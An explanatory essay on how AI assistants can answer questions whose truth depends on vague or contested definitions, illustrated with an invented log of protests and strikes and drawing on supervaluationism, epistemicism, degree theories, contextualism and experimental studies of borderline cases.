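# How AI assistants should answer when the truth depends on a contested definition

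## Questions whose answer depends on where a category ends

Many of the questions people ask AI assistants have an answer that somebody could look up or work out. Others, such as whether a strike is a protest or whether an assassination is terrorism, have no single correct answer until somebody settles where a category ends. These questions can stay open even when everyone involved knows all the facts. Philosophers have argued since antiquity about what, if anything, is true in such cases. An assistant also faces a practical problem, because the user is waiting for a reply.

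In an invented city, a clerk keeps a complete and accurate log of public events. The clerk recorded 60 large marches, 20 small gatherings and 30 strikes in year 1, and 75, 26 and 12 in year 2. A user gives the log to an assistant and asks about "protests", a word that does not appear in it.

At least four definitions of the word are easy to defend. Definition A covers large marches, small gatherings and strikes, because in each of them people press a demand together. Definition B leaves out strikes, because a strike is mainly a dispute with an employer. Definition C covers only large marches and would suit someone who studies mass mobilisation. Definition D covers large marches and strikes but not small gatherings, and would suit someone who cares about disruption.

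| Definition of "protest" | Year 1 | Year 2 | Did protests increase? | More than 100 in year 2? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: all three kinds | 110 | 113 | Yes | Yes |
| B: no strikes | 80 | 101 | Yes | Yes |
| C: large marches only | 60 | 75 | Yes | No |
| D: large marches and strikes | 90 | 87 | No | No |

The four definitions give four different counts of protests in year 2. On whether there were more than 100, A and B give one answer and C and D give the other. On whether protests increased, only D gives a no. Under D the total drops by 3, because strikes fell by 18 while large marches rose by 15. Under A, six additional small gatherings are enough to turn that drop into a rise.

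Whether the definition matters depends on the question as well as the word. The answer to "Were there more than 50 protests in year 2?" is yes under all four definitions, so nobody has to decide how to count strikes to answer it. Definitions can also agree on a yes but differ widely on the amount. Protests grew by less than 3% under A and by about 26% under B, and a newspaper would report those two figures quite differently.

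The log is made up, but researchers do dispute whether strikes count as protests. *Measuring Definition Sensitivity in LLM Annotation of Social Science Concepts* (Mamaev, Vergani and colleagues, 2026) cites one protest dataset that excludes strikes and a rival coding scheme that includes them.

### Ambiguity, vagueness, ignorance and contested categories

Someone may be unable to tell whether an event was a protest for quite different reasons, and what helps with one is often useless for another.

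A word or sentence is *ambiguous* when it has two or more distinct meanings. In "I'll wait for you at the bank", "bank" could mean the side of a river or a place that holds money, and the speaker can easily say which they mean. Ambiguity is easy to confuse with generality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011) distinguishes them with the word "aunt", which has one meaning that covers both a mother's sister and a father's sister. Similarly, definition A covers both marches and strikes without giving "protest" two senses. The word does have another sense, as in paying a fine under protest, but that sense would hardly mislead anyone reading the log.

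A word is *vague* when it has one meaning whose boundary is unclear. "Tall" is the standard example. Some people are clearly tall and some clearly are not, but there are *borderline cases* in between, where the word neither clearly applies nor clearly fails to apply. In an example from *Explaining vague language* (Égré and Spector, 2024), a person can know a woman's exact height and still be unsure whether she counts as tall. *Seeing sense* (Durant, 2018), a study of the vocabulary of law, uses a test for vagueness from the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron. A word is vague if people cannot decide whether it fits some object and they blame the word's meaning rather than a lack of information. Waldron's example is "blue", when someone holds up patches of turquoise and lavender.

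Learning that something is a borderline case can undermine a belief in a way that learning a word's second meaning does not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* gives an example of each. A person who believes that all bachelors are men can go on believing it after learning that "bachelor" is also a term for a male seal, since the second sense has no bearing on the first. But a passenger who learns that a ferry is a borderline case of "seaworthy" is no longer entitled to believe that it is seaworthy. An assistant should not treat a borderline case as a mere choice between two permissible ways of talking, because the user, like the passenger, may be about to rely on the answer.

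Vague words also give rise to the *sorites paradox*, named after the Greek word for "heap" and usually credited to Eubulides, a philosopher of the fourth century BC. One grain of wheat does not make a heap. If one grain does not, then two do not, and if two do not, then three do not. Repeating this step leads to the conclusion that a million grains do not make a heap. Each step looks harmless because a single grain never seems to make the difference, a property that philosophers call tolerance. The argument also works in reverse. If a million grains make a heap, and removing one grain never changes that, then a single grain is a heap. Most theorists think that one of the steps must be faulty, and much of the philosophy of vagueness is an attempt to say which one and why.

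One answer is that a sharp boundary exists, at some exact number of grains, but nobody can find out where it is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* explains that this epistemic theory makes vagueness a form of ignorance. Even its defenders grant that it sounds implausible. Even if the theory is right, it changes little for an assistant, which cannot look up a boundary that nobody can discover.

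*Plain ignorance of the facts* is different, and far more common. More information would settle whether the pharmacy is still open, or whether 200 or 2,000 people marched on Saturday. But ignorance can look like vagueness from the outside. The entry on vagueness describes a boy whom people cannot classify as obese or not by looking at him. His mother can weigh and measure him, calculate his body mass index, and perhaps get an answer. He is an absolute borderline case only if no possible method of inquiry would settle the matter. The same entry warns against giving up too early. Anyone can find where a snake's tail begins by tracing down from the rib cage, though the question sounds like a riddle with no answer. An assistant that replies "it depends what you mean by tail" has missed that fact, even if the reply looks philosophically careful.

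Finally, there are *contested categories*, for which informed people defend different definitions. Two people may know everything about chess and still disagree about whether it is a sport, because one thinks a sport needs physical exertion and the other thinks organised competition is enough. Each has a standard, applies it without difficulty and can give reasons for it. Some disputes are also partly about who deserves the praise a word carries. Durant, again following Waldron, describes how people explain "democracy" as representation or as direct participation while all wanting the approval that comes with the word, which is why philosophers speak of essentially contested concepts. The definition of "protest" can be contested without any dispute over praise. Halterman and Keith (2025), in *What is a protest anyway?*, compare four definitions that researchers use and decline to call any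 of them "more accurate" than the rest, since each reflects a different conception of protest and suits different work. More facts will not settle such a dispute, but argument might, or a decision to adopt one definition for the purpose at hand.

### How one word can be both vague and contested

Few words fall under only one of these headings. "Child" is ambiguous between offspring of any age and a young person, and the second sense is also vague. Political words tend to be both vague and contested, and Dowding and Bosworth (2018) explain how this happens in *Ambiguity and vagueness in political terminology*. In the simple case, a word has one scale, such as height, and the only doubt is where to put the cut-off. Researchers pick one, and a slightly different choice would usually make only a trivial difference to their results. In the harder case, the word has several dimensions. People can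 make each dimension exact, but their intuitions about the dimensions conflict, so several exact versions are defensible and none is the best. Dowding and Bosworth call both cases vagueness. The harder case produces contested categories once informed people start to take sides.

Whether an event counts as a protest depends on its size and its kind. If the user adopts definition B, which excludes strikes, the kind is settled but the size is still vague. For example, if one of the 26 small gatherings in year 2 was two people with a placard, it may be unclear whether that was a gathering at all. Usually this would not matter. Under B the total rose from 80 to 101, and a sceptic would have to exclude 21 of the 26 gatherings, and none from the year before, to eliminate the increase. But it does matter if the user asks whether there were more than 100 protests, because excluding one doubtful gathering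 lowers the total from 101 to 100.

If we instead fix the size, so that a protest needs at least 50 people, the dispute about strikes remains. A strike by 3,000 dockers is clearly a protest under definition D and clearly not one under definition C. This is also why averaging makes so little sense for contested categories. There is a middle height between tall and short, but there is no definition between counting strikes and leaving them out that both sides would recognise as theirs.

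### Four ways to reply

The user with the log has asked whether protests increased. The assistant can ask a *clarifying question* to learn what the user meant before answering, such as "Should strikes and small gatherings count?" It can give a *stated-definition answer*, which includes the definition it assumes, such as "Leaving out strikes, protests rose from 80 to 101." Or it can give a *multi-definition answer*, which reports the result under each of several definitions, such as "Protests rose from 110 to 113 with all three kinds of event included, but fell from 90 to 87 with only large marches and strikes." All three replies are open, meaning the user can see that the answer depends on what counts as a protest.

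The remaining option is the *silent guess*, one answer that rests on a definition the assistant does not mention. "Yes, protests increased" and "There were 113 protests in year 2" are both silent guesses. A silent guess is short and may be just what the user wanted. But if a colleague asks another assistant and is told there were 75, the two will conclude that somebody miscounted, when both counts are correct under different definitions.

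Research on dialogue divides the options similarly. In *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play* (Berant, Chen and colleagues, 2025), an assistant with an unclear query can guess what the user intends, list several possible intentions with a response for each, or ask for clarification. *Act or Clarify?* (2026) considers how people respond when they are unsure what a questioner wants. Someone asked about drinks can list everything on offer, which is reliable but slow, list only the non-alcoholic ones based on a guess about what the questioner wants, or ask. Neither scheme has a separate category for answering with a guess and stating the assumption behind it. That may matter little when the doubt is about which basketball team or which drink, since a user can often tell from the answer that the guess was wrong. But a user couldn't tell that from a bare "yes"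 to the question about protests.

Halterman and Keith note that researchers who wanted to sort thousands of news articles used to hire people to do it, and those people would come back from the early rounds with questions such as "Do labor strikes count?" The researchers then had to decide what they meant by a protest. A language model given only the word "protest" can produce a plausible label for every article without raising any such question. Halterman and Keith call this silent failure. The philosophical literature has a simple example of the same problem. If an executioner cuts one head off a two-headed man, has he decapitated him? A speaker can confidently answer "yes" by taking "decapitate" to mean "remove a head" without saying so, and listeners who don't notice will think the speaker knew more about decapitation than they did.

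### What the user had in mind

A clarifying question makes the most sense when the user had a particular meaning in mind, which this report calls the *intended reading*. People who use an ambiguous word nearly always have one. For example, a friend who suggests waiting at the bank means either a riverbank or a financial bank, and can say which.

When a question contains a vague word or a contested category, the user may not have had a precise meaning in mind. A user who types "did protests increase?" has perhaps pictured crowds with banners and not thought about strikes. The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce included this kind of uncertainty in his 1902 dictionary definition of vagueness. He wrote that we can't be sure whether the speaker would have counted some possible cases, through no fault of the listener, "because the speaker's habits of language were indeterminate." If an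 assistant asks such a user whether strikes count, the user will be making a decision on the spot, perhaps a good one, rather than reporting what the question originally meant.

Speakers also have less authority over where a category ends than over which sense of an ambiguous word they meant. A mother can settle that by "my child" she meant her grown-up son. But she cannot make "child" literally mean "anyone under eighteen" just by intending it, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out; listeners would think she was giving the word an unusual meaning for some special purpose. Similarly, a user can tell the assistant to leave strikes out of a count of protests, and the assistant can do so, but that doesn't show that strikes are not protests.

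The contrast has exceptions. A labour historian who asks about protests may have a firm view on strikes, and an official who works with one dataset all day probably uses that dataset's definition. A student who copies an ambiguous question from an exam paper, on the other hand, may have no interpretation in mind. Still, the difference affects how researchers can test an assistant. Berant and colleagues train theirs on conversations with a simulated user. One of their questions is how many national basketball championships Louisville has, which could refer to the men's team or the women's. Before the conversation begins, the training program picks one interpretation and gives it to the simulated user, and afterwards it scores the final answer against the correct answer for that interpretation. This works because someone who asks about Louisville normally does mean one team or the other. A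 user who never thought about strikes has no such interpretation, so nothing in that user's mind would make 113 the correct answer rather than 101.

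## Supervaluationism: what holds on every acceptable definition

Even if nothing in the user's mind favours 113 over 101, some statements about the log, such as "There were more than 50 protests in year 2", are true whichever definition the user would have chosen. Supervaluationism is a theory of vagueness that starts from such statements. Henry Mehlberg proposed the basic idea in the 1950s, and Fine (1975), in *Vagueness, Truth and Logic*, worked it out in detail for vague words.

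### How Fine's account works

Fine treats vagueness as a deficiency of meaning and illustrates it with "nice", an invented word for numbers that has only two rules: every number above 15 is nice, and no number below 13 is. The rules leave 13, 14 and 15 open, and no arithmetic will settle them, so "14 is nice" is neither true nor false. Somebody could add a rule that settles it. This would extend the meaning of "nice" without overturning anything the first two rules settled.

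A *precisification* is a way of making a vague word exact that keeps all its clear cases. "Every number from 14 upwards" is a precisification of "nice", but "every number from 20 upwards" is not, because it leaves out 16, which is clearly nice. Fine uses ordinary logic to work out whether a sentence is true or false on each acceptable precisification. A sentence that is true on all of them is *supertrue*, and one that is false on all of them is *superfalse*. Fine identifies truth with supertruth and falsity with superfalsity, so a sentence that is true on some precisifications and false on others is neither true nor false.

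Alxatib and Pelletier (2011), in *The Psychology of Vagueness*, give an example in which "tall" has only three acceptable cut-offs, at 177, 180 and 182 cm. A person of 185 cm is tall on all three, so "she is tall" is supertrue. A person of 170 cm is tall on none of them, so the sentence is superfalse. A person of 179 cm is tall only on the first, so the sentence is neither supertrue nor superfalse.

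### Penumbral connections

Fine explains why we can't use the simpler method of giving borderline sentences a third value, "indefinite", and calculating the values of compound sentences from it. Imagine a blob of colour on the border between pink and red that is also a borderline case of "small". "The blob is pink", "the blob is red" and "the blob is small" are all indefinite. "The blob is pink and red" is false, because nothing can be both, but "the blob is pink and small" is indefinite. Both sentences join two indefinite halves, so no rule that considers only the values of the halves can get both right.

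Fine calls logical links of this kind *penumbral connections*, after the penumbra, or half-shadow, of borderline cases around a word. Some link different cases of one word. Suppose 30 people and 40 people are both borderline sizes for a protest. It is still true that if a crowd of 30 counts, so does a crowd of 40, provided the crowds differ only in size. With a cut-off at 25, both count. With a cut-off at 35, only the crowd of 40 does, and with a cut-off at 50, neither does. The smaller crowd never counts without the larger one, so the conditional is supertrue even though each of its parts is neither true nor false. The reverse, "if a crowd of 40 counts, so does a crowd of 30", fails on the cut-off at 35 but holds on the other two, so it is neither true nor false.

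Other connections hold between cases that have no common scale. One of Fine's examples is that if sociology is a science, then so is psychology. An assistant that sorts many events has to respect such connections. If it counts a crowd of 30 in March but rejects an otherwise similar crowd of 40 in June, it has made a mistake, even though either verdict would be defensible alone.

The same method explains why "it is a protest or it is not" is true of a strike. The first half is true on definitions that include strikes, and the second half is true on those that exclude them. The whole sentence is supertrue because it is true on every acceptable definition, but each half is false on some of them, so neither is supertrue.

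Many people find this hard to accept because they think a true "or" sentence needs at least one true half. Fine grants that the objection has force, but replies that it confuses truth on a single precisification with truth on all of them. A true "or" sentence has a true half on each precisification, but it can be a different half each time, so neither half has to be true on all of them. Fine compares this to ambiguity. If John has gone fishing, "John went to the bank" is true if "bank" means a riverbank and false if it means a financial bank, but "John went to the bank or he didn't" is true in both senses.

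### The event log and the flat-answer rule

To apply this to the log, we first need to know which definitions are acceptable. Roberts, in *Supervaluationism Without Gaps*, requires an acceptable definition to include every clear case, exclude every clear non-case, and, among the cases in between, never admit a weaker case while rejecting a clearly better one. Suppose that large marches are clearly protests and that the status of small gatherings and strikes is open. Small gatherings and strikes can then each be included or excluded, which gives four definitions, A to D. A definition that covered only strikes would be unacceptable because it would exclude large marches.

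Suppose at first that only A, B and C are acceptable, and then add D.

| Statement | A | B | C | D | If A, B and C are acceptable | If D is too |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protests increased | True | True | True | False | Supertrue | Neither |
| More than 100 in year 2 | True | True | False | False | Neither | Neither |
| More than 50 in year 2 | True | True | True | True | Supertrue | Supertrue |
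| More than 120 in year 2 | False | False | False | False | Superfalse | Superfalse |
| If strikes don't count, protests increased | True | True | True | True | Supertrue | Supertrue |

Adding definition D is enough to make "protests increased" no longer supertrue. Whether D belongs on the list may itself depend on a penumbral connection. Someone might argue that if strikes count as protests, small gatherings must count too, since both involve people pressing a demand together. Only D, of the four definitions, breaks this link, so anyone who accepts the link can say without qualification that protests increased. Someone who thinks disruption is what matters will reject the link.

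The last row of the table shows why stating a definition helps. On B and C, strikes don't count and the total rises. On A and D, strikes do count, so the condition isn't met, which makes the conditional true as logicians read "if". "Leaving out strikes, protests rose" is therefore true on all four definitions, even when "protests rose" is not.

Fine describes the theory as a kind of "principle of non-pedantry", on which "truth is secured if it does not turn upon what one means". Varzi (2007), in *Supervaluationism and Its Logics*, likewise says that imprecision is immaterial when a statement gets the same value on every acceptable definition. If we also assume that an assistant should assert what is true and avoid asserting what isn't, then it should work out the answer on each acceptable definition. It should say yes if the answer is always yes, say no if it is always no, and bring up the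 definition only when the answers differ.

This *flat-answer rule* applies to questions rather than words. An assistant would be right to say "it depends what you mean by a protest" when asked about the threshold of 100, but the caveat is unnecessary for the threshold of 50, where every definition gives the same answer. A flat answer is sometimes possible even when the user asks for a quantity. "There were between 75 and 113 protests in year 2" is true on all four definitions, though it may not help a user who needs a single figure for a chart.

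The rule also requires only part of Fine's theory. It requires supertruth to be sufficient for truth, but it doesn't require sentences in the gap to lack a truth value. Roberts defends a version of supervaluationism that keeps the first claim and drops the second, and it gives the same flat answers. The answers are also the same if one definition of "protest" is simply correct, provided that definition is on the list, so the rule can be extended from vague words to contested categories. A labour historian who insists on A and a scholar of mass mobilisation who insists on C can both accept "more than 50". The rule's weakness is that the list may be incomplete. If the assistant never thinks of D, it will say flatly that protests increased and misinform a user who had D in mind.

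### An exact number, but no particular number

Each definition gives an exact number of protests in year 2, so "there is an exact number of protests" is supertrue. But "there were exactly 113" is true only on definition A, and each of the other three figures is also correct on only one definition. A supervaluationist therefore has to accept that there is an exact number without accepting that it is any particular number.

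Supervaluationists treat the sorites paradox the same way. Every precisification of "heap" has a cut-off, so the premise that one grain never makes a difference is superfalse and the argument is unsound. But they must then say that there is a number of grains at which a heap begins. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on vagueness, Roy Sorensen questions whether this is honest, because the supervaluationist asserts that some human being was a child at the age of *n* days and not at *n* + 1, but when pressed says that there is no sharp threshold for childhood.

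Supervaluationists reply that word order matters. They accept "It is true that there is some cut-off" but deny "there is some cut-off of which it is true that it is the cut-off", and they think a sharp boundary would require the second. Fine thinks the first sounds wrong because the number that makes it true shifts from one precisification to the next, so nobody can produce it. He also thinks part of the oddness has nothing to do with vagueness, since it seems just as arbitrary that one particular straw should break a camel's back, yet one does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the sorites describes a more pragmatic defence by Rosanna Keefe, who grants that the result is counterintuitive but argues that we should put up with it because the theory as a whole does better than its rivals.

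These replies may rescue the theory, but "there is an exact number of protests" is still a poor answer to give a user, who would naturally ask what the number is. A supertrue sentence isn't always worth saying. The flat-answer rule works best when the flat answer doesn't leave the user with a follow-up question whose answer depends on the definition.

Supervaluationism also has a logical drawback. Roberts gives the example of Mark, a borderline case of "bald". If truth is supertruth, then from "Mark is bald" we can infer "Mark is definitely bald", and from "Mark is not bald" we can infer "Mark is definitely not bald". Since Mark is either bald or not, ordinary reasoning by cases would lead us to conclude that he is definitely one or definitely the other, which is false. A supervaluationist who equates truth with supertruth therefore has to restrict reasoning by cases when "definitely" is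 involved. Users may well argue this way without noticing: "Either the strike was a protest or it wasn't, so there must be a right answer." The first half is supertrue, but the second half doesn't follow from it.

Fine has since moved away from the 1975 account. In work published in 2020, which the encyclopedia's entry on vagueness summarises, Fine argues that a case is borderline only relative to a range of cases. For a booklet, that range runs from things that are clearly not books to things that clearly are. Fine still won't deny of any given thing that it is either a book or not a book, but does deny the conjunction of these claims for every item in the range, because it would imply a sharp cut-off. Timothy Williamson, the best-known critic of supervaluationism, objects that the resulting logic rejects too many unobjectionable inferences.

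### Which definitions are acceptable?

So far this section has treated the list of acceptable definitions as exact, but in practice it seldom is. The boundary between day and twilight is unclear for much the same reason as the boundary between day and night. Borderline cases have borderline cases of their own, which philosophers call *higher-order vagueness*. Alxatib and Pelletier describe how this affects precisifications. For a population with an average height near 180 cm, a cut-off for "tall" at 200 cm is clearly too high and one at 160 cm is clearly too low. Some cut-off in between will be neither clearly acceptable nor clearly unacceptable. A man just below it may be neither clearly tall nor clearly a borderline case.

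The usual reply is to apply the method again to the word "acceptable". In the log, one way of making "acceptable" exact gives the list A, B and C, and another gives A, B, C and D. "Protests increased" is supertrue on the shorter list but not on the longer one, so the statement "it is supertrue that protests increased" is neither true nor false. Fine builds a hierarchy of sets of precisifications, sets of those sets, and so on, and sees no natural place to stop, but concedes that our intuitions run out after the second or third level: "One sees blurred boundaries, not clear boundaries to boundaries."

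Critics think this repair damages the theory. Williamson argues that once "acceptable" is vague, supertruth lacks properties that truth is supposed to have, so the two cannot be identical; Keefe has published a rebuttal. In a 1999 paper, the psychologist Nicolao Bonini, Williamson and colleagues found it implausible that people carry all these extra boundaries in their heads. Some philosophers deny that the higher levels exist, and point out that nobody talks about borderline borderline cases. Others answer that people avoid the phrase because it is confusing, just as they avoid saying "I know that I know that I know". Varzi thinks it is difficult, both in practice and in principle, to say what makes a precisification admissible.

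An assistant does not need the hierarchy. It only has to ask whether any definition it cannot clearly rule out would change the answer. If D is doubtful, so is an unqualified "yes, protests increased." The answer "Protests increased, unless you count strikes but not small gatherings" is only one clause longer and is true on all four definitions.

### Can a speaker settle a borderline case by deciding?

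Supervaluationists encourage the idea that vague words are unfinished and that speakers can complete them when they need to. Sorensen objects that speakers cannot do this. If they were free to apply a vague word to a borderline case or not, a passenger who learned that a ferry was only borderline seaworthy would have no reason to stop believing that it was seaworthy.

Judges have to rule on borderline cases and cannot simply say that they don't know. In *May Judges Sometimes Lie?* (2007), Sorensen equates those rulings with lying. If he is right, an assistant that picks a definition and announces a result seems to face a similar objection.

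The objection doesn't apply to a flat answer like "There were more than 50 protests", which is true whichever acceptable definition is chosen. It also doesn't apply to stated-definition answers, because an assistant that says "leaving out strikes, there were 101" hasn't claimed that strikes are not protests. The objection does count against the silent guess, because "There were 101 protests" presents the result of a choice as though the assistant had found it in the log.

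Supervaluationists also deny that sharpening a word changes the subject. Fine holds that a word's meaning already includes the ways it can be made more exact, much as an unfinished picture might have notes in the margin on how to complete it. Varzi uses this point to answer critics who doubt that we can learn anything about a vague language by studying exact versions of it. On this view, someone who understands "tall" already knows that a cut-off at 180 cm is a possible way to sharpen it and that one at 120 cm is not.

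Sorensen's entry describes a compromise by the legal philosopher Hrafn Asgeirsson. A judge is no better placed than anyone else to say whether a borderline case is drunk driving, but may be better placed to say whether the law should count it as drunk driving, because that depends partly on what the legislators intended. Similarly, an assistant has no special authority on whether the strikes in the log are protests, but it can give a good reason to count them if the user is studying disruption to transport.

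### What epistemicists and degree theorists would say instead

Epistemicists hold that vague words have sharp boundaries that nobody can discover. They would give the same unqualified answers as supervaluationists whenever every candidate boundary leads to the same result, but different answers when the results differ. If asked whether there were more than 100 protests, an epistemicist assistant would say that there is a correct answer but nobody can know it.

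Williamson explains this ignorance with a margin for error. We can know that something is blue only if things that differ from it very slightly are also blue; otherwise we would be right by luck. Under definition B, whether the total for year 2 exceeds 100 can depend on a single doubtful gathering. If it does, an epistemicist should not claim to know that the total exceeds 100, even after the user has excluded strikes. The assistant can still say that the total exceeds 50, because it clearly does.

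Epistemicism handles hedging well. If a man might be tall, "he is tall or of average height" is more likely to be true than "he is tall", so it is safer to assert. The theory is less attractive for contested categories. Two researchers who chose different definitions for different projects would gain little from hearing that one of them has found the true boundary of "protest" and that nobody will ever know which. An epistemicist assistant could still say "leaving out strikes, 101", since that sentence is true on this theory too.

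Degree theorists hold that truth comes in degrees, usually represented by numbers from 0 (completely false) to 1 (completely true). In the standard version, the degree of "not P" is 1 minus the degree of P. An "and" sentence takes the lower of its two halves' degrees, and an "or" sentence takes the higher. A degree-theorist assistant might say it is "fairly true" that a crowd of 30 is a protest, and truer that a crowd of 40 is. This approach suits words that depend on a single scale, and people do talk this way.

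The standard rules still give the wrong results for penumbral connections. If "it is a protest" is true to degree 0.5, so is "it is a protest or it is not", and so is "it is a protest and it is not". The rules also fail to explain hedging, because adding an alternative that is no truer than the original does not change the degree. Some degree theorists, such as Dorothy Edgington, avoid these results by rejecting the rule that the degrees of the parts determine the degree of the whole. Edgington's version keeps classical logic.

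Fine doubted that degrees of truth make sense for words with several dimensions, such as "chair" and "game". An assistant can report that "protests increased" holds on three of the four definitions, as long as it doesn't present the claim as 75% true. That figure depends on how somebody drew up the list. Splitting D into two versions with slightly different size thresholds could lower it to 60% without any change in the events or in what people mean by "protest".

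### People who accept "tall and not tall"

Supervaluationism can also be read as a theory of how people actually use vague words, which experiments can test. Bonini and colleagues asked 652 students at Italian universities about vague words. Some gave the smallest height that makes it true to call a man tall, and others gave the greatest height that makes it false. In the first study the averages were 178.3 cm and 167.2 cm, leaving a range of about 11 cm where neither group would commit itself. Bonini and colleagues attributed this range to ignorance. In their view, people treat "tall" as having a sharp boundary, aren't sure where it is, and would rather leave a man out than wrongly include him. Alxatib and Pelletier thought a truth-value gap explained the range at least as well, and ran their own experiment.

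Seventy-six undergraduates at Simon Fraser University in Canada saw a picture of five men in a police line-up, who appeared to be 5'4", 5'7", 5'11", 6'2" and 6'6" tall. The students answered true, false or can't tell to statements that each man was tall, not tall, "tall and not tall", and "neither tall nor not tall". The 20 statements were in a different random order on every sheet. Nearly everyone called the tallest man tall and the shortest man not tall, but the students disagreed about the 5'11" man.

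| Statement about the 5'11" man | True | False | Can't tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| He is tall | 46.1% | 44.7% | 9.2% |
| He is not tall | 25.0% | 67.1% | 7.9% |
| He is tall and not tall | 44.7% | 40.8% | 14.5% |
| He is neither tall nor not tall | 53.9% | 42.1% | 3.9% |

The first two rows give gap theories some support. Far more students rejected "he is not tall" than accepted "he is tall", although the two responses are equivalent in classical logic. That makes sense if some students thought neither description quite held. The last column is a problem for epistemicists. "Can't tell" was the natural answer for students who thought there was a hidden fact they didn't know, but few chose it. As a referee pointed out, though, some may have avoided it because it sounded like giving up.

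The bottom two rows are hard for supervaluationists to explain. "He is tall and not tall" is false on every precisification, so it should be superfalse, yet more students accepted it than rejected it. Of the 34 who accepted it, 11 had also called both halves false. Degree theorists can't easily explain those 11 either, because under the standard rule an "and" sentence can never be truer than either half.

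Alxatib and Pelletier counted 13 of the 76 students as answering the way a supervaluationist would, because they accepted "neither tall nor not tall" and rejected "tall and not tall". Alxatib and Pelletier admit that this criterion is a stretch. A strict supervaluationist would reject both sentences, since the man is either tall or not tall on any exact cut-off, which makes both superfalse. Only 18 students rejected "tall and not tall" without also accepting "neither tall nor not tall", so at most 18 of the 76 answered as a strict supervaluationist would.

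A similar experiment shows that the result isn't limited to height. Ripley (2011), in *Contradictions at the borders*, showed 149 students at the University of North Carolina seven pairs of shapes, in which a circle was progressively closer to a square. Each student rated one sentence for all seven pairs, on a scale from 1 (disagree) to 7 (agree). One version was "The circle is near the square and it isn't near the square." Average agreement was highest for a pair in the middle range, at 4.1. That average understates how strongly individuals agreed, because they differed on which pair was borderline. Most students gave a 6 or a 7 to at least one pair. Only 14 gave every pair a 1, the rating one would expect from people who think a contradiction can never be even partly true.

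One possible explanation is that people change the standard for "near" halfway through the sentence. Ripley therefore included "The circle both is and isn't near the square", which uses "near the square" only once, and the middle pairs got the highest ratings there too. Égré has proposed a different kind of explanation, in which people perceive heights with some random error and compare them with a personal criterion that can move. The model is meant to explain how often people accept "tall and not tall" compared with "tall" or "not tall" alone.

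Alxatib and Pelletier's own explanation still uses precisifications. They suggest that "tall" can mean tall on every precisification or tall on at least one, and that listeners choose the stronger meaning unless it would make the sentence absurd. Listeners therefore give "he is tall" and "he is not tall" their strong meanings, and neither is true of a man who is 5'11". "He is tall and not tall" would be absurd on the strong meaning, so listeners use the weak one. They take the sentence to say that he is tall on some ways of drawing the line and not on others, which is a true and fair description of a borderline case.

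If this is right, the experiments show that people don't always mean "on every precisification", but they are compatible with the flat-answer rule. The proposal is tentative, and both experiments used simple words with one scale, so it is less certain how people treat words such as "protest". A user who writes that a strike "is and isn't a protest" is probably describing a borderline case, and the assistant need not correct the logic. If listeners give plain statements the stronger meaning, they will take "yes, protests increased" to mean that protests increased on every reasonable definition, so the assistant should say it only when that is true.

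## Contextualism: how a conversation sets the boundary

The flat-answer rule gives every user the same reply, whatever they want it for. Contextualists about vagueness think this ignores how context affects what is true. They hold that what a vague word applies to depends on the context, including the speakers' purposes and what they have already said to each other.

Almost everyone accepts a mild version of this. Shapiro (2006), in *Vagueness in Context*, gives the example of a person who is tall for a male accountant but short for a professional basketball player. Ziółkowski and Zyglewicz, in *Truth-conditional variability of color ascriptions*, describe experiments in which even slight changes of context affected whether people judged sentences like "these walls are brown" to be true.

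Naming the comparison group doesn't remove the vagueness, because "tall for a basketball player" has borderline cases too. A word can also depend on a comparison group without being vague. In the survey *Contextualist theories of vagueness*, Åkerman (2012) invents the word "tall\*" for anyone above the exact average height of the relevant group. Its boundary moves from group to group but is sharp within each one. Contextualists therefore make the stronger claim that the boundary of a vague word can keep moving after the comparison group is settled, and that vagueness consists in this further movement. They disagree about what moves the boundary.

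### Lewis on conversational score

*Scorekeeping in a Language Game* (Lewis, 1979) compares a conversation to a baseball game. At any point the game has a score, and what counts as a correct move depends on it. A conversation also has a "score", which includes what the participants take for granted and how precise they expect each other to be.

Conversation differs from baseball when somebody makes a move that the score doesn't allow. A batter who walks to first base after three balls, when the rules require four, has broken the rules. But if someone remarks that all Fred's children are asleep, and nobody knew Fred had children, everyone normally starts taking it for granted that he does. Lewis calls this *accommodation*. The score changes to make the remark acceptable, provided nobody objects.

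Lewis applies this to vague words. Like a supervaluationist, Lewis treats a sentence as true if it is supertrue, meaning true on every reasonable way of drawing the line. Lewis adds that people also assert sentences that are "true enough", meaning true on a large enough share of those ways. The required share varies between conversations. "France is hexagonal" is true enough for many purposes. If someone says that Italy is boot-shaped and nobody objects, the standards are low and France can be called hexagonal. If someone instead points out how Italy differs from a boot, the standards rise and France no longer counts as hexagonal.

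Lewis noticed that standards rise more easily than they fall, and didn't know why. The philosopher Peter Unger argued that hardly anything is flat, because for almost any surface we can find a flatter one. We call the pavement flat, agree that a desk is flatter, and then seem forced to take back what we said about the pavement. Lewis replies that Unger has raised the standards, and that the pavement was flat by the standards in force when we said so. An assistant can accidentally do the same by saying "Strictly speaking, that depends on how you define a protest" to a user who only wanted a rough figure. The answer sounds careful, and Lewis writes that raising standards can seem commendable "even when we know that it interferes with our conversational purpose".

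Accommodation doesn't excuse an assistant for silently guessing a definition. In Lewis's examples, the standard shifts because listeners can tell what they are going along with. Anyone who hears that Italy is boot-shaped knows that the speaker is talking loosely. But if the assistant says there were 113 protests in year 2, the user can't tell that the figure includes strikes, so the user's silence isn't agreement to include them and doesn't make 113 correct.

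### Shapiro and Raffman on verdicts along a series

As Åkerman reads Lewis, the score affects only what is acceptable to say, not what "bald" or "flat" applies to. Shapiro goes further and holds that the meaning of a vague word, the facts and the comparison group together leave some cases open, so competent speakers can go either way. On this view, a verdict on such a case is true in that conversation if the others accept it. According to *Vagueness & Discourse Dynamics*, a competent speaker who is asked whether a borderline bottle in a series of wines is expensive may say yes, say no, or decline to answer.

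A verdict limits what the speaker can say next. Suppose a speaker classifies crowds in descending order, from 100 people down to one, and calls each a protest until reaching 34. It would be odd to say that 35 people are a protest and 34 are not. Shapiro accepts a principle of tolerance that rules out treating two such similar cases differently within one context. But the speaker can't keep saying yes down to a crowd of one, and has to switch somewhere. Shapiro argues that the verdict on 34 changes the context. The verdict on 35 was true when the speaker gave it, so the speaker made no mistake, but it conflicts with the new standard and is removed from the conversational score.

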